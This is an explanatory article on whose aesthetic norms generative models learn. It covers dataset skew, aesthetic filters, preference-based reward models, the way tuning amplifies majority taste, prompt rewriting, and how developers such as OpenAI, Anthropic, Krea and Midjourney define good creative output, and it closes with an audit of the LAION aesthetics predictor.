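# Whose aesthetic norms generative models learn, and how developers define good creative output

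## How a generator comes to favour some styles over others

Generative models are programs that produce images, music, stories or poems from a short written request, called a prompt. Developers build them in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of existing works, and in post-training, developers adjust it so that people like its output better. Both phases need some idea of what makes a work good, which people disagree about. An aesthetic norm is a standard, written or unwritten, by which a group judges a work good, beautiful or well made. Norms usually belong to a tradition, a practice of making and judging art with its own forms, rules and recognised authorities. For example, a Hindustani vocalist and a Nashville producer would criticise the same recording for different reasons.

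A generator's norms are easiest to see in its default, which is what it produces when the user doesn't specify a style. Someone who types "a house" or "a love song" leaves the architecture, light, tempo and tuning open, so the model has to fill them in. A Western-centric default fills them in with European or North American forms, or pulls the output towards those forms even when the user asked for another tradition. The default builds up from the decisions of people who compile datasets, engineers who set thresholds, and raters, the people whose scores or choices developers record to train or test a model. No one chooses it as a whole. Engineers need a number to maximise, even though philosophers still dispute whether there is a standard of taste common to everyone.

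### Quality, fidelity and merit

Suppose a user asks for a watercolour of a fishing village. If the picture has a smeared patch in the sky or a fisherman with six fingers, it fails on technical quality. If it shows a city, or is an oil painting, it fails on fidelity to the request. If it has none of these faults but the user finds it dull, the complaint is about aesthetic merit, on which traditions differ most.

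Developers try to measure image quality, aesthetics and prompt following separately. For the image model *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a second model that reads images and text scored every training image. Image quality covered sharpness, artifacts and anatomical errors; aesthetics covered composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression; and prompt following covered how well the image matched the requested subject and style. But developers draw these categories differently. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, the aesthetic score includes a detector for malformed structures, a kind of flaw that *Intern Lumina U2* counts under image quality. A Cubist portrait could lose marks under either scheme because its anatomy is deliberately distorted.

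Content and form also need to be distinguished. Content is what a work depicts, such as a pyramid, a kimono or a break-up. Form is how the work depicts it, through brushwork, palette, perspective, metre or tuning. A generator could put a sari in every picture of India but light each one like an American advertisement, and counting the saris would not reveal the American style of lighting.

### What enters the training set and what the filters remove

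The large public image collections pair pictures from the web with the text attached to them on their pages. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) took English captions from three such collections for images of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, and used a language model to identify the country each caption named. Of the images whose country they could identify, 48.0% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from African countries and 1.8% from South American countries. A country's share correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82). The shares also depend heavily on the caption language. In the Spanish captions of one collection, South America's share was 26.4%. Keeping only English captions therefore excludes many images from other parts of the world. LAION, the non-profit whose data trained early versions of Stable Diffusion, did this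 for its aesthetics dataset, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) note in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. The country figures describe only the content of the images, such as where the houses are, and not how they were photographed or painted.

Developers next filter the collection, commonly with an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores a work's appeal without seeing the request that produced it (LAION's is the best known). Tencent started with about 5 billion images and kept about 0.6 billion after removing small, blurred, duplicate, unsafe and otherwise poor ones. It then graded the remaining images with its own scorer, trained on comparisons made by people or by other models. Tencent said the scorer was meant to reflect its "internal criteria for visually appealing and trainable images", and the scores helped determine the mix of images used in training.

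Other developers use the aesthetic score to filter training images. *Intern Lumina U2* first removes images that lack required text or match their prompts poorly, then removes the 30% of the remaining images with the lowest aesthetic scores. Together, all its rules keep 45% of the images from one photograph source and 46% from the other. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raises the minimum aesthetic score from 3.0 to 4.6 as training moves to higher resolutions and later adds a second evaluator with its own cut-off, so the model finishes training on the most strictly selected images.

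A filter can favour some styles even when none of its rules mention beauty. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes one that MOSI, a Chinese developer, tried and abandoned. The filter required moderate brightness, saturation below 0.8, a minimum of visual complexity and little watermarking, along with limits on size and shape. It kept 43.35% of 1.18 billion images. MOSI then trained two otherwise identical small models, one on the filtered images and one on the full set. The model trained on filtered images did worse on three of four benchmarks and about the same on the fourth, and its score for rendering text was 0.12, compared with 0.52 for the other model. Each model was trained only once, at low resolution, and the filtered set was less than half the size of the full one, so the test cannot show which rule caused the worse results. Still, a cap on saturation and a minimum for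 complexity would exclude many posters and other flat graphic work. MOSI now keeps blurred or watermarked images and describes the flaw in the caption, so users can still get that look by asking for it.

### From votes to a reward

Pretraining on these images gives a model that can imitate many styles. To steer it, developers collect preference data, records of which of two or more outputs raters chose or what scores they gave. Choices between two works have become the usual format. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scoring model for generated music, favours them because listeners do not share a rating scale and one listener's scale drifts between sessions, while choosing between two pieces requires no scale.

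The voters are people who choose to take part or are hired to do so. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare the outputs of competing models. Kim and colleagues pooled some 17,500 training pairs from a similar site for music, from paid crowdworkers and from professional musicians. The crowdworkers behind one of their four sources never saw the prompts, so their votes may reflect the music's quality or merit but cannot show how well it matched the prompt.

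Developers then clean the data, removing some raters as well as errors. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters. When they chose prompts for the tuning stage, they also dropped every non-English prompt and those centred on obscure named subjects, because an early trial on unfiltered prompts deteriorated much faster. As a result, the generator is tuned only on English requests. *Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter filtering of raters for HPSv3, a widely used image scorer. Candidates had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists before they could rate, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among the raters went into training. A picture that half the raters loved and half hated would be excluded. Taylor and colleagues object to the common practice of treating disagreement as noise, because disagreement can come from differences in the raters' lives.

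The votes that remain go into a reward model, a model that developers train on preference data to predict human judgement and whose score they then use to tune or rank a generator. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two works, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Ban and colleagues fit this equation for images, and Kim and colleagues fit it for music.

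The equation includes a term for each work but not for the rater. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, sometimes treats each rater as having their own hidden reward function, but the standard method fits a single function for all raters.

### How 41% of the votes can become 3% of the output

Suppose 70% of raters choose style A over style B 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose A only 10% of the time. A's pooled share is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. Under Bradley–Terry, this gives A a narrow lead in reward, equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36.

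Now the developer tunes the generator. The standard method in language models maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's spread of outputs has moved from the original's. At the optimum, each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Dividing the result for A by the result for B gives a simple rule:

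new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If β = 0.1 and the original model makes A and B equally often, the tuned model's odds of making A rather than B are exp(3.64), or about 38 to 1, so it makes A about 97% of the time.

Tuning raises the odds in the raters' votes to the power 1/β. The votes favour A by 1.44 to 1, so when β is 0.1, tuning raises 1.44 to the tenth power. The objective favours higher reward, and nothing in it encourages the model to match the split among the raters. Because A's reward is always slightly higher than B's, the model does best by choosing A nearly every time, and only the penalty holds it back. A small β makes that penalty weak. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the rule in this form and puts the usual β for language models between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the odds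 in the example pass a thousand trillion to one. With no penalty, the best policy is to produce the top-scoring output every time, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows.

Whether this exaggeration is a fault depends on why 41% of the votes went to B. In the example, 27 of those 41 points come from people who reliably want B, and the other 14 from the majority group, whose members occasionally pick it. But identical raters who each picked A at random 59% of the time would produce the same pooled figure. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one standard dataset for chatbots, that much of this disagreement is probably random error, and that some exaggeration of the majority view helps correct it. That seems right when raters are judging six-fingered hands, but when they are choosing between ink wash and oils, the exaggeration discards a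 real taste. A developer cannot distinguish these cases from the pooled votes.

The result also depends on how often the original model produces each style. If it produces A only 10% of the time, the same tuning still raises that to 81%. But a style that the original model never produces, such as one lost at the collection stage, stays at zero whatever the raters prefer, because the rule multiplies the old odds. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this as the extreme case of what it calls preference collapse.

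The 97% is a theoretical end point that image developers may not reach. Tencent and Ban's group both use a different procedure, which generates a batch of images for each prompt and shifts the model towards those with above-average rewards and away from the rest, and Ban's group chose among checkpoints from the first 150 steps. Even so, when Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best early model, one of the two recurring faults was a drift towards photorealism. Asked for a picture in the storybook style of Elsa Beskow, the untuned model kept the style, but the tuned one made something close to a photograph, changing the form despite an explicit request. Slocum and colleagues found a similar narrowing in fiction. When they had a conventionally tuned language model write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept repeating the same name, gender and family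 tie.

What would change the result? The table applies the rule to the example, from an even start.

| Tuning | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, β = 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| One reward, β = 0.1 | 97% | 3% |
| One reward, β = 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| One reward, β = 1 | 59% | 41% |
| A reward for each group, β = 0.1, each group served by its own | 70% | 30% |

At β = 1 the output matches the votes, but a larger β preserves defects as well as styles. Suppose 99% of raters reject a certain flaw, and the original model shows it in nine images out of ten. The tuned model still shows it in about one image in twelve at β = 1, but practically never at β = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting the penalty into two separately weighted parts, one for staying near the original model and one for keeping the output varied. In theory they can then recover the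 59/41 split. In their experiments, quality began to fall before that point, and an intermediate setting worked best.

If each group has its own reward, the majority nearly always gets A and the minority nearly always gets B, so the output across all users splits 70 to 30. This requires knowing which group a user belongs to and keeping the rewards separate to the end. A developer who averages the rewards, weighted by group size, gets A 96% of the time, close to the result at the start of the example. Deliberately serving several tastes is called pluralistic alignment, and there is more than one way to attempt it.

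Image developers now use separate rewards for different criteria, but they still pool the raters' judgments. Tencent tunes on four rewards: match with the prompt, aesthetics, rendered text, and "naturalness", which favours natural textures and physically plausible lighting and is itself a photographic norm. It also varies the weights by type of request, giving the aesthetic score more weight for portraits. Ban and colleagues combine a preference reward with a checklist of what the prompt asked for and, where the user seems to want strict adherence, a penalty for unrequested additions. In comparisons judged by a model, the tuned generator beat the untuned one 64% of the time, compared with 51% for tuning on preference alone. To keep images from drifting into photorealism, they added a detector that cancels any positive preference reward when the style departs from the request.

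A fidelity reward of this kind helps people who like style B and ask for it by name. It does little to change the default style, because when a prompt names no style, the checklist has no style requirement to check. Scoring technical quality separately could make the default favour A somewhat less, if raters chose A partly because its hands were drawn better, but any part of the 59% that came from taste alone would remain.

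### Choices made after training

After training a generator, companies can still adjust its output. They write guidance on how it should behave, which is one kind of specification. A specification is any statement of what counts as good output, whether a written guideline, a rating instruction or a score to maximise. Many image systems also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. Users typically cannot turn off this rewriting, and on the ordinary web interfaces they cannot read the rewritten prompt.

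Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined how DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 rewrite prompts. They wrote 280 everyday prompts such as "a living room" and submitted each one first without a country, then for 31 combinations of language and place. In all three systems, the rewritten prompts for the United States were closest to those with no country named, though this may be partly because both were in the same language. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, a few words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in most rewrites, whatever the topic. The systems also added pyramids to prompts for Egypt and sombreros to prompts for Mexico.

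Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts changed the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos became typical in pictures of Australia, and cobblestones in pictures of Britain, only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the image models added some stock markers without being prompted. The test covered four English-speaking contexts and a smaller study of Switzerland, so the evidence that rewriting changes the pictures is stronger for those places than for the others. These findings all concern content, so a picture of a Finnish living room with snow at the window could still follow anyone's idea of good composition.

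Prompt rewriters also reflect people's tastes. For *PromptEnhancer* (2025), a language model drafted several rewrites of each prompt, an image model turned them into pictures, and people picked the best, which produced 485,119 training examples. Those people's choices shape the output of every later user who types a short prompt. The rewriter can influence images even when it isn't running. After tuning on rewards, Tencent trains the image model on the plain prompt to imitate the overall layout it would have produced from an enhanced one. The generator then makes the rewriter's additions itself, so an auditor has no rewritten prompt to read.

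## What developers write down about good creative work

Reward models and prompt rewriters encode their makers' taste as numbers that users can't read, but some developers also put their standards into words. OpenAI and Anthropic publish general rules for their chatbots that include a few passages on creative work. Companies that make image and music generators publish technical reports and model cards that briefly describe a model's training, uses and limits.

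### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) uses the Model Spec, a public document it revises every few months, to describe how it wants its models to behave. The edition of 27 October 2025 has a section headed "Be creative", in which OpenAI says it wants the model to give the user "delightful surprise" in creative tasks by going beyond the obvious, to look for unexpected connections between ideas, and sometimes to pass over the safest option. Creativity should not come at the expense of truthfulness, clarity or usefulness. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this section in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026, though both updates included small edits.

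The section has two worked examples. In one, a user wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas property. OpenAI approves of "The House Always Wins" and marks "vegas living" as a cliché. In the other, a bakery needs a tweet about a Mother's Day discount, and OpenAI prefers three playful versions to a plain announcement that repeats what the user typed. Both examples are promotional writing in English, and in both the better answer relies on wordplay. The section contains no poem or story and doesn't mention artistic traditions.

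Surprise is an aesthetic norm, and not every tradition puts it first. Painters of Orthodox icons work from established designs, so a patron who ordered an icon of Saint Nicholas might well regard an unexpected composition as a mistake. OpenAI also doesn't specify whose expectations the model should exceed, which matters because a phrase that is stale in one language may be new to readers of another.

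In a second section, "Be clear and direct", OpenAI tells the model to avoid "purple prose", hyperbole and clichéd phrases by default. The section is about communication in general, but it covers "embedded content" as well as the reply itself, which can include a story. Applied to fiction, it would favour plain modern prose over styles such as the ornate prose fashionable in Elizabethan England.

Users can easily override "Be creative" and "Be clear and direct" because both are guidelines. OpenAI gives each instruction in the spec a level of authority. Nobody can override the root rules, which mostly prevent serious harm. Users can override a user-level default only by saying so, but they can override a guideline through hints, such as the context or their history. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. The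 spec would therefore allow a model to infer from a request in Urdu that the user wants the conventions of Urdu verse, and to follow them, though neither section includes an instruction to make that inference.

Some of the personality guidance is harder to override, such as the instruction to be "rationally optimistic", which is a user-level default and so takes an explicit request to change. OpenAI wrote it to guide how the assistant talks to people and doesn't say whether the assistant's stories should be hopeful too.

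It is unclear how far the spec shapes actual poems and stories. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test suite for measuring how well they do. The suite includes a request for a haiku, but the grading covers only whether the model kept to the required format, not whether the poem is good. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reports a pilot consultation in which about 1,000 members of the public gave input on the spec as a whole. The same post lists creativity with factual accuracy among the basic standards of competence, although people can't check a joke the way they can check a fact.

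Between January and May 2026, OpenAI announced five changes to the default tone or style of ChatGPT's Instant models. The models became more conversational in January and more measured in February. Two updates in March cut overly declarative phrasing and teasers, and one in May cut bullet points. OpenAI attributed one of these changes to user feedback and didn't say who had judged the other four to be improvements. Users who dislike the result can choose another base style from a menu and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emoji.

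### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It treats creative work mainly as a question of whether to help. A novelist who wants to write a realistic crime may be asking for information that a criminal could use, so Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of the creative project against that risk. Anthropic also hopes that Claude can be playful and creative and appreciate beauty. But the document gives no criteria for a good poem or story, and no advice like OpenAI's on surprise and purple prose.

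Anthropic addresses differences between traditions, though not specifically in art. It wants people of many traditions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude, and it asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. This presumably means Claude shouldn't turn every folk tale into a three-act screenplay, but Anthropic leaves that inference to the model. Users can change many stylistic defaults, such as by asking for cruder language or harsher criticism of a draft. The constitution doesn't fully apply to some of Anthropic's specialised models.

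The document is of little use for finding out whose taste Claude has learned. It was never meant as a style guide, and a company's raters can define good writing through their choices even when the company has no written definition.

### Krea's case against averaged taste

Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025. It built the model with Black Forest Labs, a German developer that supplied the base model. Krea wanted to avoid the "AI look", the generic polish by which many people recognise a generated picture. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's announcement, lists simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and a collapse in colour grading among the signs of this look.

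Krea blamed pooling everyone's preferences. Its announcement, as quoted in *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025), said that large and varied data helps with goals that have an objective right answer, such as correct anatomy, legible text or following the prompt. But for aesthetics, Krea called mixing different tastes "almost adversarial". Its example was one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. A model could learn to please either one from that person's own ratings, but merging the ratings produces a model that isn't biased enough towards either style to satisfy anyone.

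Krea stated this belief without a calculation, but the Bradley–Terry model shows when it would hold. Suppose the photography fan's hidden scores are 9 for a fashion photograph and 3 for a minimalist drawing, and the drawing fan's are the reverse. Both give 7 to a soft, symmetrical portrait, so it is neither fan's favourite. When the choice is between the portrait and the fashion photograph, the photography fan picks the portrait only 12% of the time, but the drawing fan picks it 98% of the time. The portrait's pooled share is 55%, and by symmetry it gets the same share against the drawing. If a developer then tunes a generator on those votes with β = 0.1, starting from equal amounts of each style, 79% of its output will be soft portraits.

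The result depends on how much people like the compromise. If both users gave the portrait 5 instead of 7, its pooled share would fall to 45% against each user's favourite, and only about 6% of the tuned model's output would be portraits, with the rest split evenly between the two favourites. So pooling votes produces blandness when people find the compromise nearly as good as their own favourite and strongly dislike the other group's favourite. That is plausible for pictures, since a pleasant portrait offends few people, but it would need to be tested, and Krea assumes it.

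Krea's remedy was to choose an aesthetic and train its model towards it. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, the team first trained the model on fewer than a million images that matched its own aesthetic standards, including some generated by its earlier model, Krea 1. It then collected preference data from people who understood the project's goals. Their task was closer to judging whether a picture fitted the house style than to reporting what they liked, as raters usually do.

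Most published descriptions define that style by what it avoids, so it is less clear what it consists of. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" because its images are realistic and diverse and lack oversaturated textures. Krea uses the word differently, to mean a deliberate bias towards one artistic direction, which would normally reduce diversity. The model card, *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, does mention a focus on "aesthetic photography", so people who want woodcuts, for example, were not the main audience.

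Black Forest Labs also reports that the model beat earlier open models in human preference tests. If so, many raters apparently shared Krea's dislike of the glossy finish, and a team that rejects averaged preferences can still come close to what many people want. But these results don't show that the model serves traditions outside photography any better than its rivals do.

### From one taste to many styles

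A year later, Krea (2026) introduced Krea 2, its first image model built from scratch, and complained that most models tend to give users something "polished, safe, and nice". *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes the broader aim of covering many styles and letting users move between them. Krea has since published a report on the model's successor, Krea 3.

Lee and colleagues object to filtering training images by aesthetic score, because a scorer may reject motion blur or softness that an artist intended. They added aesthetic filters as the training resolution rose, but only to remove extremely poor images, not to show the model more of the high-scoring ones. They also excluded AI-generated images from pretraining. They found that even a small proportion biased the model's output, because such images are easier to learn. FLUX.1 Krea's developers had used AI-generated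 images in fine-tuning.

To check that the data covered enough subjects, the team ranked English Wikipedia articles by how well linked they were, kept the top 90%, and removed subjects that couldn't be drawn. It then searched its captions for the roughly 5 million remaining concepts and favoured images of the rare ones. This check is much more thorough than most developers describe, but it still relies on what English-language editors think deserves an article. A local festival or a regional school of painting without an English page wouldn't be on the list. The search also only matches names in captions, so it can confirm that the data includes pictures labelled "Madhubani painting", after the folk style from Bihar in India, but not whether there are enough good ones for a model to learn how the style fills a page.

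The later stages return to a central standard. The team fine-tuned the model on a small, hand-picked set of "highly aesthetic images", which the report doesn't define. In-house annotators, who knew the model's strengths and quirks, then supplied the human preference labels. The report's account of this stage doesn't give their number, artistic training or where they come from. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the main reward was a single "general aesthetic" one, used alongside rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding malformed structures. Lee and colleagues fitted the aesthetic reward with a Bradley–Terry model, so it gives each picture one score for everybody, even though they describe aesthetic rewards as "inherently subjective".

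The Krea 2 team did try to prevent a uniform default style. It found that the system's prompt expander, a model that rewrites prompts, can settle into one safe style that earns high rewards. The team therefore added a reward for visual differences among images generated from the same prompt. Variety quickly disappeared when the team reduced the weight of this reward too far, so it kept the reward on throughout training.

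The fix is practical, but its score measures variety without regard to tradition, comparing images by the features that a general-purpose vision model extracts from them. Four wedding pictures could score well by differing in palette, crop and lighting, even if they all followed the conventions of the same bridal magazine. The team also tilted the expander slightly towards photographic descriptions for prompts that call for realistic pictures, and says the aim was not to impose a house style.

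Users can avoid the default in two ways. They can upload one or more reference pictures and set how strongly each should influence the style, which helps when they cannot describe the look they want. More technical users can download Krea 2 Raw, which Krea (2026) describes as the base version from before the additional post-training. It predates the in-house preference tuning but still reflects Krea's choices about pretraining data.

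### Midjourney's ratings and personal profiles

Midjourney, an image generator known for its painterly default style, gets much of its information about taste from its customers. They choose the image they prefer from pairs on its website, and the company has rewarded its most active raters with free computing time. When it introduced personalisation in June 2024, Midjourney explained, more candidly than most developers, that prompts leave much unspoken and that its models fill the gaps with preferences that combine the biases of its community.

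Personalisation means adapting the output to one user's recorded or inferred taste. Midjourney users rate pairs of images until the system has enough choices to build a profile, originally about 200. Adding a short code to a prompt applies the profile, and users can apply each other's profiles by sharing codes. In version 7, released in April 2025, Midjourney turned personalisation on by default and required users to build a profile before using the model. A separate setting controls how strongly the system's artistic styling affects the picture, and a "raw" mode reduces that styling.

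This moves the standard from the community towards the individual, but the company still chooses the pairs. If none of them contains anything like a Persian miniature, a user who loves miniatures can't show it by voting, and their profile will record only their preferences among the styles they were shown. Midjourney's help pages explain how to make and use a profile, but not how the ratings change the model or how much the wider community's votes still count once a profile is active. Krea has announced that it also wants to build models that learn a user's taste and improve with use.

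### Which story structure to assume

Developers can build a standard for good writing into the page layout of a writing tool. Fabula, a story-writing tool developed with writers, plans a story as scenes and beats. A beat is a small unit of action in which something changes, such as a character learning a secret. These terms come from theatre and screenwriting, and the structure carries Western assumptions about storytelling. Fabula's makers chose not to enforce a story grammar on writers.

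A story grammar is a set of rules for what parts a story must have and in what order. Psychologists who wrote such grammars in the 1970s typically required a setting, a character with a goal, attempts to reach it, and an outcome. Stories in the East Asian four-part form that the Japanese call *kishōtenketsu* don't need a character with a goal. They introduce a situation, develop it, turn to something apparently unrelated, and then bring the two together, often with no central conflict. A tool that enforced the 1970s rules would wrongly flag a missing goal in these stories as an error.

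Leaving the grammar out lets a writer depart from the plan and avoids the need for a separate template for every tradition, but it doesn't make the plan neutral. A writer using a tool organised by scenes has to think in scenes at first, and someone adapting an oral epic full of refrains and digressions has more to undo than someone drafting a thriller. Still, the writer can see the plan on the screen and object to it, which a user can't do with a reward model.

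### A music developer that states only its limits

Some developers publish no standard for good creative work. Stability AI's model card for Stable Audio Open, a 2024 generator of short music clips and sound effects, doesn't describe what makes a clip good. In the card, Stability AI warns that the model doesn't perform equally well across musical styles and cultures, and that the training data, which came from the online collections Freesound and the Free Music Archive, doesn't represent all cultures equally.

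Such a warning is useful but too general to act on. A musician can't tell from it whether the model will handle a West African drum pattern badly or not at all. It also describes the problem only as a lack of training data. A model could be trained on plenty of recordings from a tradition and still tend to produce clips with the steady beat and smooth mix of commercial pop, if its developers or their raters liked that sound.

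### Who sets the standard and who can change it

| System or document | Who sets the standard | What is public | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI, after some public consultation | The written guidance | Creative style, by request or through context |
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | The full text, which has no criteria for good art | Many stylistic defaults, by request |
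| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's team | The reasoning and an outline of the training | The prompt, or the downloadable weights (non-commercial licence) |
| Krea 2 | Krea's curators and in-house raters | The method, but not who the raters are | Reference pictures, or the weights from before preference tuning |
| Midjourney | Its community, then each user | How to rate images and use a profile | A personal profile and the strength of the styling |
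| Fabula | Its makers, working with writers | The scene-and-beat plan | The structure of the story |
| Stable Audio Open | No stated standard | Data sources and general limits | The prompt, or the downloadable weights |

A developer can publish a standard for creative work without making it specific. OpenAI's guidance is public, but "delightful surprise" could describe a limerick or an opera, so people judging whether a particular poem achieves it still have to apply their own norms. Krea's taste is much more definite, but outsiders have to infer it from the pictures. To argue that either company undervalues a tradition, a critic would need both the written standard and a sample of the judgements made under it, and neither company's documents include such a sample.

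The options in the last column also differ in how much effort they require from the user. Requesting ornate prose takes a few words, provided the user knows that plain prose was a choice. A Midjourney profile takes several minutes of rating, and retraining downloaded weights takes suitable hardware, technical skill and a collection of good examples. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* observes that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will use long prompts and fine-tuning to avoid the AI look.

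## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and the raters behind it

Most developers keep their aesthetic scorers private, so outsiders can rarely check whose judgements the scores reproduce. LAION published its predictor in 2022, along with lists of the images it had scored. Researchers have since run the predictor on museum collections and traced its training scores to a photography contest website and roughly 300 AI enthusiasts.

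### How the predictor scores a picture

The predictor estimates how someone would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It never processes the picture directly. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, first converts the picture into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that summarises its content and appearance. The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

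score = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈ + b

The e's are the numbers in the embedding, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to people's ratings. The released network has several layers, but they are all linear, so they reduce to this one sum.

The predictor's score is a weighted sum of the features in the CLIP embedding, so each feature adds or subtracts points at the same rate in every picture. If softness lowers the score of a product photograph, it also lowers the score of a misty Whistler nocturne, unless CLIP encodes the two kinds of softness differently.

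Christoph Schuhmann, the German schoolteacher who founded LAION, built the predictor on his own. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, reported that some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose a simpler one because its ranking of LAION's images looked best to him. His own taste therefore influenced the scores, along with the raters'.

### What the cut-off did to Stable Diffusion's training data

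Schuhmann scored 2.37 billion images with English captions and published overlapping subsets with different minimum scores. About 600 million images scored 5 or more, 12 million scored 6 or more, and 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the images in the first subset, so a small change in the cut-off produces a very different collection.

The first Stable Diffusion models used a cut-off of 5. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed them, version 1.4 trained for 431,000 steps with no aesthetic filter and then for 740,000 steps, 63% of the total, on images that scored above 5. It could still learn something from low-scoring images in the early steps. CompVis warned that the model often treats "white and western cultures" as the default, and attributed this to the English captions. CompVis used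 the aesthetic filter in addition to filtering for English captions, and the model card includes no comparison that would separate their effects.

It is harder to tell how much developers rely on the predictor today. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI named LAION's datasets as a source for its early models but described the training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "a wide variety of data". Researchers also use the predictor to score generated images, so it can influence which generators look successful even when it has no role in their training.

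At least one current dataset uses the predictor. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) describe an open collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators. From its two largest sources, LAION and another web collection called COYO, they dropped every picture that scored below 5 or was too small. This reduced the two sources from more than 2.8 billion images to about 91 million. After further cleaning, they still supply 62% of the collection, so Schuhmann's scores from 2022 affect any model trained on it.

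Other projects, including *WeLM-Image* and *Intern Lumina U2*, filter with different scorers. *LACON* (2026) criticises developers for discarding over half of their raw data this way, and proposes keeping nearly all of it with a quality label attached, much as MOSI uses its captions to describe flaws.

### The audit

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 works scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for "high-quality" images in research. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of the 177. All 177 were by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania.

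| Museum department | Works | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more | Number scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 3.9% | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% | 0 |
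| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0.02% | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% | 0 |

The museum has few modern works, so Taylor and colleagues also scored 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose artists are mostly Western painters of the mid-1800s to mid-1900s. Édouard Cortès painted Paris boulevards in the rain, and 208 of his 214 works scored at least 6.5. So did 168 of the 170 works by Antoine Blanchard, who also painted street scenes. Only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's did. No abstract painting scored 6 or higher.

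Paintings by Cortès and Blanchard also skew the figures for subject matter. In WikiArt, 12% of cityscapes score 6.5 or more, compared with 5% of portraits and 4% of landscapes. But if nearly all of the two men's pictures count as cityscapes, removing them lowers the rate for cityscapes to about 4%. The predictor may give high scores to wet pavements and lamplight more than to cities.

The third part of the audit used the captions in LAION's own dataset. Taylor and colleagues compared how often words for groups of people appear in captions of images scoring 6.5 or more with how often they would appear there by chance. Captions that mention women were more common than expected, and those that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. "Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 of the high-scoring captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20 and "transgender" in 9. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists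 or Christians were also more likely to belong to high-scoring images than those that mention Jews or Muslims.

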